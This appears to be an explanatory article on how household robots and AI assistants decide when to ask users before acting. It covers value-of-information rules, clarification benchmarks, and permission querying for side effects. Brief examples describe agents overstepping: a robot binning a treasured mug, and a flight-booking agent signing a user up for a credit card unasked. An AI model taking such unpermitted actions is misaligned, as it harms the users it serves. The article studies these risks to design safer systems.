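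A user could shorten the search by pointing out 19 treasured things. But by then she may have named most of what she wanted to protect, and the robot could just remember the list. Examples of heirlooms from other people's homes would be easier to collect, but using them would assume that hers are similar. The guarantee would also be an average over people, so Jeanne, whose boxes are full of treasured things, could have much worse coverage than a neighbour who keeps almost nothing.

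Ding and colleagues propose a compromise. They divide the model's confidence in each group by how common the group is, so rare groups are no longer at a disadvantage. On the plants, the average set grew only to 2.57 species, and the number of species covered at most half the time fell from 421 to 180. In the earlier example, the mug on the windowsill had a 17% chance of being special when 2% of all mugs were. Dividing gives 8.5 for "special" and about 0.85 for "ordinary", so "special" now comes first. A mug in a cupboard had a 1.1% chance, which gives 0.55 for "special" and 1.01 for "ordinary", so "ordinary" still comes first. The correction relies on clues such as the windowsill, so a treasured mug kept in a cupboard is still likely to be missed.

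Designers can also give extra weight to groups they care about. Ding and colleagues did this for 33 at-risk species and improved their coverage with only slightly larger sets. Botanists had already listed those species, but nobody has a similar list of a user's heirlooms.

Octadion and colleagues estimate the cut-off for a group that has no calibration examples. They use the image classifier's internal weights, since groups with many close neighbours are harder to recognise. On a standard image collection, this raised coverage of the worst group by about 6 percentage points, 42% of the gain from a method with access to the right answers. The method requires the classifier to have learned the group already, and heirlooms have no common appearance to learn.

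Octadion and colleagues also found that with fewer than about 35 test examples in a group, they couldn't show an improvement even when the method used the right answers. If 2% of objects are heirlooms, someone would have to label about 1,750 objects to check whether a robot had become better at recognising them.

### Unsure about trifles

Confidence thresholds and prediction sets both measure how unsure a system is about the right action, but not how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the model gives 52% to putting the white mugs on the left of the shelf and 48% to the right. Both options pass the 15% cut-off, so the robot interrupts the user with a question she doesn't care about. For the chipped mug, a model that better predicts what most people want might give 95% to binning it and 4% to leaving it. Only binning passes, so the robot bins the mug without asking.

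Better calibration wouldn't prevent this. If 95 of every 100 owners would want such a mug thrown away, 95% is the right confidence. The other five would lose something they could never replace, and the robot's rule gives that loss the same weight as putting a mug on the wrong side of the shelf.

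## When an answer is worth the interruption

Decision theory has a standard way to account for the size of a mistake. In his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, Ronald Howard imagined a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and asked what the company should pay to learn the lowest rival bid. The company can work out its expected profit both with and without knowing that bid when it chooses its own. The difference is the *value of information*, and the company should pay no more than that.

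For a question Q with answer q, and a choice of actions a with reward R, the value is

VoI(Q) = E[max over a of E(R | a, q)] − max over a of E(R | a)

The first term is the average result of choosing the best action after hearing the answer, and the second is the result of choosing the best action now. If every possible answer would lead to the same action, the two terms are equal and the question has no value, even if the assistant would learn a lot from the answer.

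Analysts measure this value either as the increase in expected utility or as the most one should pay for the answer. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* proves that the two measures always rank answers from different decisions in the same order only if the decision maker is risk-neutral. The scores in the kitchen example add up, which amounts to risk neutrality, so the two measures agree here.

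### Two thresholds instead of one

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) used expected utility to decide whether an assistant should act, ask or do nothing. His system, LookOut, ran inside Microsoft's email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut, which had learned from about 1,000 example messages, estimated the probability p that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

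Each option has one utility if she wants the meeting and another if she doesn't. The expected utility of acting, for example, is

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, not wanted)

The expected utility of each option is a straight line when plotted against p, the probability that the user wants the service, and the best option at any p is the one whose line is highest. Acting is usually best when the user wants the service and worst when she doesn't. Doing nothing is the reverse, and asking is in between in both cases. So LookOut does nothing when p is low, asks when it is middling and acts when it is high, and the thresholds are where the lines cross.

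The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is absorbed in other work, an unwanted appointment window annoys her more, so LookOut requires a higher probability before it acts. Users could change the utilities or set the two thresholds themselves. Horvitz directly assigned a utility to asking instead of deriving it from what the system would do with the answer. That derivation takes only a few lines in the kitchen case.

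### The rule for one mug

Let p be the chance that the mug is special, b the benefit of clearing away an ordinary one, L the loss from discarding a special one, and c the burden of a question. Leaving the mug alone scores 0. Assume for now that the user answers truthfully.

1. Without asking, the robot can bin the mug, which has an expected value of (1 − p)b − pL, or leave it, which scores 0. It picks whichever is larger.
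2. After asking, it bins an ordinary mug and leaves a special one, so the expected value is (1 − p)b before the cost of the question.
3. The value of asking is the difference:

(1 − p)b − max(0, (1 − p)b − pL) = min(pL, (1 − p)b)

If the robot would otherwise have thrown the mug away, the answer is worth pL because it can prevent a mistake. If the robot would have left the mug alone, the answer is worth (1 − p)b because it can let the robot clear the windowsill.

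The robot should ask only if this value exceeds c, which requires p to be between c/L and 1 − c/b. With b = 1, L = 100 and c = 0.2, the range is 0.2% to 80%. Outside this range the robot shouldn't ask. It should bin the mug if p is lower and leave the mug alone if p is higher.

Now suppose the robot puts the mug in a box in the garage instead of binning it, so the user can get it back with little trouble if she misses it. If that lowers L to 2, the range becomes 10% to 80%. The table applies both ranges to the three mugs from the earlier calculations, where the chance of being special was 17% for a mug standing apart on a windowsill, 2% for a mug the robot knows nothing about, and 0.04% for one from a matched set. All three mugs are chipped, so the robot has a reason to get rid of them.

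| Mug | Chance it is special | Value of asking, L = 100 | Robot should | Value of asking, L = 2 | Robot should |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone on the windowsill | 17% | 0.83 | ask | 0.34 | ask |
| Nothing known | 2% | 0.98 | ask | 0.04 | box it |
| From the matched set | 0.04% | 0.04 | bin it | 0.0008 | box it |

With L = 100, asking about the unknown mug is worth slightly more than asking about the windowsill mug, although the windowsill mug is more likely to be special. The robot wouldn't bin either mug without permission, and it is more likely to get permission for the unknown one. Ranking the questions by information gain would reverse the order, because a truthful answer removes 0.66 bits of uncertainty about the windowsill mug and only 0.14 bits about the unknown one.

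The formula also limits the question's value to b, however large L is, because the robot can always leave the mug where it is. High stakes are a reason not to act, but they are a reason to ask only if there is something to gain from acting. If interrupting the person is worse than leaving the windowsill cluttered, the robot should never ask about the mug. That would change if, for instance, builders were coming to replace the windowsill, because leaving the mug there would then cause a problem and b would be much larger.

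### How sure to be about a thousand objects

With a lower limit of 0.2%, the robot has to be 99.8% sure a mug is ordinary before it throws it away without asking. An 80% confidence threshold is far too low for an irreversible action.

Even 99.8% is less reassuring over many objects. If a robot discards 1,000 things, each with a 0.2% chance of being special, it will destroy two treasured objects on average, and the chance that it destroys at least one is about 86%. This still counts as break-even, since two losses and 1,000 questions each total 200 points. If a user finds that absurd, her numbers don't match her preferences. Setting L at 100 and c at 0.2 means that losing a treasured mug is exactly as bad as answering 500 questions. If she would answer up to 5,000 questions to save the mug, L should be 1,000, the lower limit falls to 0.02%, and the robot should ask even about a mug from the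 matched set.

A question can be worth more if it covers several objects. With L = 100, asking about a single mug from the set is worth only 0.04. Asking whether any of the six is special would be worth 0.24 if she named the exceptions, which is just enough to justify the interruption.

A robot's designers would also struggle to show that its probabilities are accurate at this level. If they checked objects that the robot considers safe to discard and found no special ones, they would need to check about 1,500 to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of such objects are special. With L = 2, they would only have to show that fewer than 10% are special, and 30 objects would be enough.

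Making an action reversible is therefore often a better use of effort than improving the robot's guesses. But the garage box works only if the user notices in time. If there is a 10% chance that she notices the mug is missing only after someone has emptied the box, the average loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8, and the lower limit drops from 10% to 1.7%. The robot should then ask about the unknown mug after all.

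Horvitz recommends the related tactic of doing less but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing a time. The robot could likewise wash the chipped mug and put it back on the windowsill, which is useful whether or not the user treasures it.

### Doing the calculation in words

The formula works because the kitchen example has two possible users, two answers and three numbers. Real requests have no such list. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present a system called REVOIR that has a language model fill in the missing pieces. At each turn it works as follows:

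1. The language model writes several guesses about what the user wants, in ordinary sentences. These guesses are called *particles*. The model scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the scores become weights that add up to 1. This is the system's belief.
2. The model proposes several questions. For each question and each guess, it simulates the answer that a user with that intention would give.
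3. After each simulated answer, it updates the belief, drafts the action it would then take, and scores that action against every guess.
4. It averages these scores, subtracts the costs, and compares the result with the value of acting immediately.

The two values it compares are

V(ask) = E[value of acting after the answer − cost of the answer − cost of the question]

V(act) = expected reward of acting now + E[value of acting again after a correction − cost of the correction]

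The system asks if V(ask) is larger and acts otherwise. If the user can't correct the action, the second part of V(act) disappears.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" in their formulas for the value after the answer, rather than the improvement over acting now. For a mug from the matched set, their figure would be 0.9996, but binning the mug without asking is already worth 0.9596, so asking adds the same 0.04 as before. Both conventions lead to the same decision, because comparing the two values is the same as checking whether their difference is positive.

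Information gain is a special case of this method. If the reward depends only on how sure the system is of the user's intention, and there is no penalty for asking, V(ask) − V(act) equals the information gain.

### When the user can correct a mistake

Users often correct an assistant that gives a wrong answer, but earlier methods for deciding when to clarify mostly assume that the conversation ends once the assistant acts. The assistant can learn from a correction too, and the user has to make one only when something has gone wrong, whereas a question takes up her time even if the assistant's first guess was right.

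REVOIR estimates the chance that the user will correct it as 1 minus the weight of its leading guess. If that guess has a weight of 60%, the estimated chance of a correction is 40%.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several versions. One language model played the user, and another graded the final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model. The information-gain version of REVOIR uses the same belief but chooses questions to reduce uncertainty, and the confidence rule asks until the belief is concentrated enough. ReAct is a common prompting method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. The first two rows use the largest word limit tested.

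| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.562 |
| Information gain | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 0.556 |
| Confidence rule | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |

When the user could correct it, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions and scored slightly higher. The information-gain version hardly changed its behaviour, because its calculation ignores whether a mistake is easy to fix. The differences in score are small, and even a model that was shown the right answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.62. Taking a majority vote over 20 ReAct attempts was more accurate than REVOIR, scoring 0.564 without corrections, but used more than three times as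 much text. The main reason to use REVOIR is that it asks fewer questions.

This experiment also penalized messages in an unusual way. The system counted words and applied no penalty to a message shorter than the user's chosen limit. A brief question about a mug would therefore not have been penalized, even at an inconvenient moment.

More importantly, a wrong answer about a film does no damage. REVOIR's estimate gives a rejected answer a reward of about zero, and the user loses only the effort of correcting it. This is like setting L close to 0, where acting first is nearly always sensible. But correcting a mistake about the chipped mug is useless once the rubbish has been collected. The formal framework lets a designer include a penalty for wrong actions, but these experiments don't show how well the system would estimate that loss.

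### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to ask fewer questions when they think for longer. They ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort, and at every level above "low" it asked very few questions. The extra effort improved its answers only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers attribute this to the models spending the extra reasoning on composing a better answer rather than on checking whether they know enough to give one. All of these were small models, so the largest ones may behave differently.

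Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers, with some reasoning, beat every method that asked questions, because they listed the actors from all the versions of the film at once. The grading favoured this approach by not penalising length. But as with washing the mug and putting it back, a question isn't needed when one action is good enough under every interpretation.

### Breakfast for sixteen simulated people

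The household benchmark ADAPT, the source of the earlier figures for robots that never or always ask, is a closer test. Patel and colleagues wrote preferences for 16 simulated people and combined them with eight breakfast tasks, in scenes with about 162 movable objects each. Some preferences depend on circumstances, such as using the espresso machine if there is one and making pour-over coffee otherwise. A short program checks whether the agent satisfied each preference. If the agent never makes the tea, all the preferences about tea count as violated.

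Patel and colleagues also proposed a training method, Reflection-DPO, to teach a model when to ask. A "student" model attempts the task without knowing the person's preferences. At each step, a "teacher" model with the full list of preferences outputs the action it would have taken. When the two models' actions differ, the student proposes a question that might have led it to the teacher's action. If the answer makes that action sufficiently more probable for the student, the question becomes the training example. Otherwise, the method uses the teacher's action, or skips the step if the student gives that action too low a probability. Training then makes the chosen question or action more likely than the student's original action.

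The step that proposes questions was essential. Without it, the trained model satisfied only 16.5% of the preferences of people it hadn't seen in training, compared with 28.6% for an untrained model that never asked. The trained model had learned to copy a teacher that never needed to ask, but it lacked the teacher's information.

The table compares methods on people who were not in the training data or the examples. All the methods use Llama 3.1 70B. STaR-GATE is an older method that trains a model on its own most successful attempts.

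| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| STaR-GATE | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Model decides for itself | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, with other people's preferences as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Full list of preferences given | 65.5% | 0 |

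Reflection-DPO asked more when more preferences applied, which the untrained methods did not. But its training didn't penalise questions, and it asked four or five more than there were preferences to discover. REVOIR did better with about two questions and no training. (It scored 58.8% on "seen" people, but their preferences were among the examples in its prompt, so that figure says little about a new user.)

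The detailed results suggest that REVOIR's improvement came from how it represents a person's preferences rather than from its rule for deciding when to ask. In its first form, REVOIR's belief consisted of six complete profiles of a person. Without examples, that version used the same rule but satisfied only 33% to 36% of new people's preferences, no better than a model left to decide for itself when to ask. The improvement came when the belief was a list of 16 separate statements, such as "prefers butter over oil", each with its own probability. The list helps with choosing questions, but it also gives the planner 16 reasonable guesses about what a person wants for breakfast. None of the reported comparisons keeps the list and changes only the rule, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from better questions.

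The low number of questions is also only a partial success. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtract 0.0005 for each question, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1. With five or six preferences, satisfying one more adds about 0.18, so it would be worth asking up to about 360 questions to do so. REVOIR stopped after two, with nearly half the preferences still unsatisfied. Some of those failures were cooking mistakes, which no answer could have prevented. But the gap between 56.0% and 65.5% suggests that useful questions remained and that the system either didn't generate them or underestimated their value.

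In these tests, REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. That suits making breakfast better than clearing a kitchen, where the robot may not find what it should ask about until it opens a cupboard.

### Raising the stakes and the price of a question

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) varied how much a mistake matters, which neither of these tests did. Its agent estimates the improvement from each question, as in Howard's definition, subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, and asks the best question if the result is positive. The agent had to guess an animal from 100 candidates for a reward of 1, or diagnose one of 15 diseases from a real conversation between a doctor and a patient for a reward of 10. In two other tasks, it predicted which of three flights a user would choose, after seeing five of her earlier choices, and shopped online from requests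 with the details removed.

Dong and colleagues compared this agent with ones that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves, or asked until their confidence passed a threshold. They tried nine settings of the adjustable methods and kept the best one for each penalty per question, which a designer couldn't do in a new situation. The value-of-information agent, which had no such settings, matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With the same penalty per question, it kept asking longer to make a diagnosis than to identify an animal.

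The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash did on the animal and diagnosis tasks combined as the penalty for each question increased. The scores are rewards minus these penalties.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | confidence threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | confidence threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
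| 0.10 | confidence threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | no questions | 0 | −0.96 |

The best confidence threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.5 as the penalty for each interruption rises, so no single threshold works everywhere. The last two rows matter more for a household robot because they cover the conditions where that penalty is high. At the highest penalty, the agent would have done better to ask nothing.

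An agent with accurate probabilities that asks only when the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking should not, on average, do worse than if it had never asked. The negative score therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, the task with ten times the reward. Such errors do little harm when the penalty for each question is small, but when it is large, the penalties can outweigh the benefit of the answers.

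The setting was also simpler than a kitchen. The agent had a fixed set of actions and questions, and the simulated user chose from a short list of answers. A wrong diagnosis scored zero, so even the "high-stakes" task had no penalty like the −100 for the mug. The agent also couldn't choose to leave things as they were.

### Careless answers and looking one step ahead

The kitchen rule assumes a truthful answer. Suppose instead that the owner of a treasured mug is busy and absent-mindedly says "bin it" one time in twenty. For the windowsill mug, with its 17% chance of being special, Bayes' rule gives

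P(special | "bin it") = (0.17 × 0.05) / (0.17 × 0.05 + 0.83) ≈ 1.01%

With b = 1 and L = 100, binning the mug breaks even when the chance that she wants to keep it is 0.99%. The chance is still higher than that after she tells the robot to bin it, so the robot should leave the mug alone whatever she answers. The question that looked worth 0.83 is therefore worth nothing, because her answer can't change what the robot should do.

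A second question would fix this. If her slips are independent, two "bin it" answers in a row would leave only a 0.05% chance that the mug is special, and the robot could safely bin it. Asking once, and again only after a "bin it", would gain 0.79 and lose about 0.37 to the interruptions. But both REVOIR and the agent built by Dong and colleagues look only one question ahead, so they would calculate that the first question can't change what they do and never get to the second. The same problem arises if the user's sister might also treasure the mug, since the user's permission alone isn't enough. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that looking one step ahead is short-sighted. Looking further quickly takes much more computation, because each simulated answer leads to a new set of possible questions.

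Careless answers are hard to study with simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a simulated user who replied to a fifth of the requests for clarification with something like "Just go with your best guess", and REVOIR still performed well. But this user never gave wrong information, and a wrong answer is more dangerous than an uninformative one when the action is irreversible.

As a check on the simulated user, nine annotators judged whether an assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations. The simulated user was dissatisfied in 18 conversations, but people would have accepted the answer in ten of them. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than the experiments assume. The comparison covers only factual questions, not preferences that people were attached to.

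### Putting a number on attachment

The value of 100 for losing the mug is invented, and there is no obvious way to measure it. *Information Systems in Management Science* describes the same problem in business decisions, where the value of information is simple to define but extremely difficult, if not impossible, to apply to real situations. The price people put on even an ordinary mug depends on whether they already own it (the endowment effect), so asking someone to price her grandmother's mug is unlikely to give a stable figure.

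The robot may not need an exact figure for L, though. A rough one is enough for objects it has some reason to suspect. With c = 0.2, it should ask about the windowsill mug if L is above about 1.2, so the decision is the same whether L is 10 or 10,000. For the unknown mug, L has to exceed 10. The exact size of a large loss matters only for a mug from the matched set, where L would have to exceed 500.

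The decision about the windowsill mug is more sensitive to the small numbers. If the harm from interrupting is 0.9 instead of 0.2, because the user is on an important call, the robot should leave the mug for later. Researchers have measured the harm interruptions do to people, but no one has measured the harm of losing a grandmother's mug. A user who can't say what L is can still set a limit directly, as LookOut allowed, such as telling the robot to ask before it throws away anything that isn't food or packaging. Rules about what an agent may change take this further and need no probabilities.

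### Preferences that get a probability of zero

The calculation fails if the system never considers that the mug might be special. Then p = 0, so min(pL, (1 − p)b) = 0, and the question appears to have no value however large L is.

REVOIR depends on its language model to generate the right possibilities. For ADAPT, the prompt gives nine kinds of breakfast preference as examples, from seasoning to portion size, and requests 16 statements. A model that follows these examples will produce guesses about butter and toast, but not about which mug to use for coffee. The model can add a guess about the mug if the user mentions it while answering another question, but otherwise REVOIR has no basis for asking about it.

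A designer could reserve a small probability for possibilities the system hasn't listed, much as KnowNo adds "an option not listed here" to its list of actions. For single objects, this does little to help the robot choose which ones to ask about. With L = 100 and c = 0.2, a reserve above 0.2% would make the robot ask about everything it would otherwise discard, and a smaller one wouldn't make it ask about anything.

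One open question about the whole kitchen can be worth asking even when a question about any single object is not. Suppose the robot is about to discard forty objects, each with a 0.1% chance of being special to the user, and discarding a special object loses 100 points. The expected loss across all forty is 40 × 0.001 × 100 = 4 points. If the robot asked "Is there anything here I shouldn't throw away?" and the user named every special object, the question would be worth all 4 points. If she remembered a special object only one time in four, it would still be worth 1 point, five times the penalty for asking an ordinary question.

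## Asking permission for side effects

A robot that has never considered that the mug might be special can't work out that it's worth asking about. A stricter rule avoids this problem by letting the robot change only what the user has explicitly allowed. The robot then only has to notice that it hasn't been given permission to throw the mug away, even if it has no idea the mug might be special.

The rule comes from research on *side effects*, which are changes an agent makes to the world outside its task. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives the example of a housekeeping robot that leaves doors open to work faster, which lets the cat escape. The user could have told it to keep the doors shut, but people lack the time, patience or foresight to list everything a robot might disturb, and they may wrongly assume that it has common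 sense about cats.

### Free, locked and unknown features

Zhang, Durfee and Singh sort the features of the world into three sets. The agent knows that it may change the *free* features, such as its own position, and that it must never change the *locked* ones, such as a vase the user has warned it about. The rest are *unknown*, meaning the agent doesn't know whether the user would allow it to change each one.

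Until the user answers, the agent treats every unknown feature as locked. The best plan it can follow under this restriction is called the *safely-optimal policy*. To find it, the agent chooses x(s, a), the expected number of times it will take action a in state s (with later steps counting for less), so as to

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), with x(s, a) = 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value

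Here r(s, a) is the reward for the action, and further constraints keep the plan physically possible. The restriction also covers temporary changes, so the agent can't open an unknown door even if it would close the door afterward.

This problem doesn't include L, the loss from discarding a treasured mug. Under the earlier rule for one mug, the robot could throw the mug away without asking if the chance that it was special was below c/L. As L grows without limit, that threshold falls to zero, so the strict rule treats every possible loss as infinite. This overstates how much most people value their keepsakes, but it means they don't have to put a number on the loss.

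### Which changes are worth asking about

In the main example, a robot in a simulated building has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. It doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, move any of three boxes (which might contain something fragile) or open either of two closed doors. The robot would consider four routes:

| Route, fastest first | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Across the carpet | carpet |
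| Through an open door, moving box 1 | box 1, door 2 |
| Through the open door, moving box 2 | box 2, door 2 |
| Through the open door and around all the boxes | door 2 |

A feature is *relevant* if the best plan would change it under some set of permissions. The carpet is relevant because the robot would cross it if the user allowed it to. If she didn't, the robot would use one of the other routes, so box 1, box 2 and door 2 are also relevant. Box 3 and door 3 are irrelevant because the best plan wouldn't move that box or open that door under any set of permissions.

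The robot finds the relevant features by planning repeatedly. It first plans as though it were free to change every unknown feature. This produces the carpet route, so the carpet goes on the list of relevant features. It then locks the carpet and plans again, which adds box 1 and door 2 to the list. It keeps locking different combinations of the listed features until it has covered them all and no new ones appear. Four relevant features have 16 combinations, but the robot can skip 11 of them. For instance, if the carpet route is best when nothing is locked, it is still best when only the boxes are locked. Zhang, Durfee and Singh proved that this procedure finds every plan that could turn out to be the best permitted one.

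A question about an irrelevant feature has no value of information, because no answer would change the robot's plan. In the kitchen, the framed photograph on the wall is irrelevant, but the chipped mug is relevant because the robot would bin it if permitted. Relevance doesn't depend on how likely the robot thinks the user is to object, so the mug is relevant even if the robot is certain that it is rubbish. Unfortunately, everything else the robot would move or discard if permitted is relevant too.

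Some permissions are useful only in combination. The robot gains nothing from permission to move a box unless it may also open door 2. If the user allows door 2 but not the carpet, the robot has a permitted route, but it is the slowest of the four. The robot then has to decide whether it is worth asking about the boxes too.

### One interruption, several features

Suppose the robot may interrupt the user only once, to ask about at most k features. For each of them, she says whether the robot may change it. Call the set of features it asks about Q, and the set she would allow C. The robot can use a permission only if it has asked for it, so its result is

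u(Q, C) = the value of the best plan that changes only free features and features in both Q and C

The robot has to choose Q without knowing C. Zhang, Durfee and Singh use *minimax regret*, a criterion that needs no probabilities. The regret of a question is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different one, in the worst case:

MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

The robot asks the question with the smallest MR(Q).

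In an example with invented numbers, the robot has to take the kitchen rubbish outside and already has permission for a 10-minute route through the garage. A route across a pale rug would take 2 minutes, one that requires moving a chair would take 5, and one that requires moving a box and opening a side door would take 3. The robot may ask about one thing.

| Question about | Worst case | Regret |
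|---|---|---|
| Rug | she would allow only the chair | 10 − 5 = 5 minutes |
| Chair | she would allow only the rug | 10 − 2 = 8 minutes |
| Box | she would allow only the rug | 10 − 2 = 8 minutes |
| Side door | she would allow only the rug | 10 − 2 = 8 minutes |

The robot therefore asks about the rug. It would ask even if it were nearly certain she would refuse, because the criterion doesn't depend on how likely each answer is.

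Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested their algorithm in a simulated office, a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. A carpet-free route along the edge always gave the robot a safe plan to improve on. Over 1,500 layouts, the algorithm always found a question with the smallest possible regret, and it was much faster than searching every set of k relevant features, where k is the number the robot could ask about. The best existing shortcut, which adds features to the question greedily, often did as well when k was small. It did worse as k grew, until k approached the total number of carpets and the choice of which ones to ask about hardly mattered. The algorithm's advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

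Another experiment gave the simulated user a fixed probability of allowing each change. When that probability was very low, questions rarely helped, and when it was very high, the greedy shortcut did about as well as the minimax-regret question. For probabilities in between, the minimax-regret question did better. No real people answered these questions, so the results concern only how well the robot chooses what to ask.

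In an extension useful for households, a user might allow the robot to open a door if it closes the door afterwards, which is a separate permission from leaving it open. When the robot could ask about both permissions, the greedy shortcut produced a question only about the door. The minimax-regret question covered the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step. Someone might similarly let a robot wash her grandmother's mug if it puts the mug back on the windowsill.

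### When no permitted plan exists yet

The 2018 algorithm starts from a safe plan and improves it. In many homes, the robot has no safe plan to start from, because every way of doing the task disturbs something. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) therefore looks for the order of questions that most quickly finds a permitted plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, the robot stops and tells the user that it can't do the task safely. This version does use probabilities, in that the robot has an estimate of how likely the user is to allow each change.

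Their example has two routes to a switch. One changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 could be a door on both routes, and features 2 and 3 could be rugs, one on each route. There is a 50% chance that the user would allow a change to the door, and a 60% chance for each rug.

The best approach is to ask about the door first, because if she refuses, no more questions are needed. A plausible but worse approach is to pick the route she is most likely to allow and ask first about the part of it she is most likely to allow, which is a rug.

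1. **Door first.** Half the time she refuses, and the robot is finished after one question. Otherwise it asks about a rug. With probability 0.6 she allows it, making two questions in total, and with probability 0.4 the robot has to ask about the other rug, making three. The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7 questions.
2. **Rug first.** With probability 0.6 she allows the rug, and the door settles the matter on the second question. With probability 0.4 she refuses it, and the robot asks about the other rug. If she refuses that too, it stops after two questions, and if she allows it, the robot needs a third question about the door. The average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 2.24 questions.

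Finding the exact best order of questions takes too long in larger problems, so Zhang, Durfee and Singh score each feature by its expected progress towards both possible conclusions. To show that a permitted plan exists, the robot needs two permissions, one for the door and one for either rug. To show that none exists, it needs a refusal on each of the two routes. Permission for the door would give it one of the two permissions, and a refusal would block both routes, so the door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Permission for a rug would also give it one of the two, but a refusal would block only one route, so each rug scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5.

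This score can lead the robot to choose a poor question if one conclusion is much more likely than the other. With a 90% chance of permission for the door and 10% for each rug, the robot still starts with the door and asks 2.71 questions on average. Using a second score that also accounts for how likely each conclusion is, the robot starts with the rugs and asks 2.09 on average.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested both scores in simulated rooms with up to 14 carpets. Both came close to the smallest possible number of questions, and the second came slightly closer. With 14 carpets, finding the exact best question took about 41 seconds each time, while choosing one with either score took far less. In a larger space with 40 carpets, too many to solve exactly, the second score again came closest to the ideal.

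Good questions can't make a task possible if the user won't allow the side effects it requires. In the first example, the chance that any permitted route exists is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 42%, so more often than not the robot will have to report that it can't reach the switch, however well it chooses its questions.

### Testing the case for caution

The argument for the strict rule has four premises:

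1. Some changes would upset the user in ways that the robot can't predict.
2. The robot knows what each of its actions will change, and which of those changes the user has already permitted.
3. The user knows which changes she would accept, and answers correctly.
4. A robot that changes nothing without permission does no harm.

If all four premises are true, the robot should not change any unknown feature until the user permits it. The chipped mug is good evidence for the first premise, but the other three have weaker support.

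The second premise requires somebody to give the robot a suitable list of features, which both papers assume has been done. The robot can't protect anything that is missing from the list. If the list only counts mugs, for example, the robot could still swap the grandmother's mug for a new one. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) gives the example of a software agent that, while booking a flight, also signs the user up for a credit card to get her a better deal. Hardly anybody listing features for booking flights would think to include the number of credit cards the user holds.

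Somebody also has to decide which features an instruction makes free. This is easy for an instruction to turn off a switch, but "Clear the kitchen" is vaguer. A language model may interpret it as permission to throw away any obvious rubbish, and so classify the chipped mug as free. The strict rule would then let the robot bin the mug without asking. Not knowing this user's preferences would cause the same harm as before, but at an earlier step.

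The models also assume that the robot knows exactly what its actions will do. A real robot could drop the mug while washing it. If outcomes are uncertain, designers can limit how often the robot ends up in a forbidden state, but the guarantee is no longer absolute.

The third premise makes the strict rule less cautious than the probabilistic one in some cases. In the earlier calculation, which allowed for careless answers, the robot left the windowsill mug alone even after the user said "bin it". Under the strict rule, her answer makes the mug free, and the robot throws it away.

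The fourth premise fails whenever leaving something alone has consequences. Zhang, Durfee and Singh assume that features stay as they are unless the robot changes them, but milk left on the counter spoils. Caution can also stop the robot from doing the task at all, as in the example with the door and the rugs. Some tasks can't be done without side effects. The method in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) handles both avoidable and unavoidable side effects, but its tests were also in simulation.

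Two further assumptions affect the method's efficiency more than its safety. The first is that the user's answer about one feature reveals nothing about any other. A robot that has permission to throw away one white mug must therefore ask about the next, unless its designers specify that permission for one covers both. This leads to unnecessary questions, but it also stops the robot from assuming that the user would give up a brown mug because she gave up a white one.

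The second is that the robot has enough time to compute its questions. In the worst case, each relevant feature it finds doubles the number of plans it must compute, so ten features need about a thousand plans and twenty need about a million. Designers can use approximations without making the robot less safe, because it still acts only on permissions it has received. A poor approximation leads to a less useful question.

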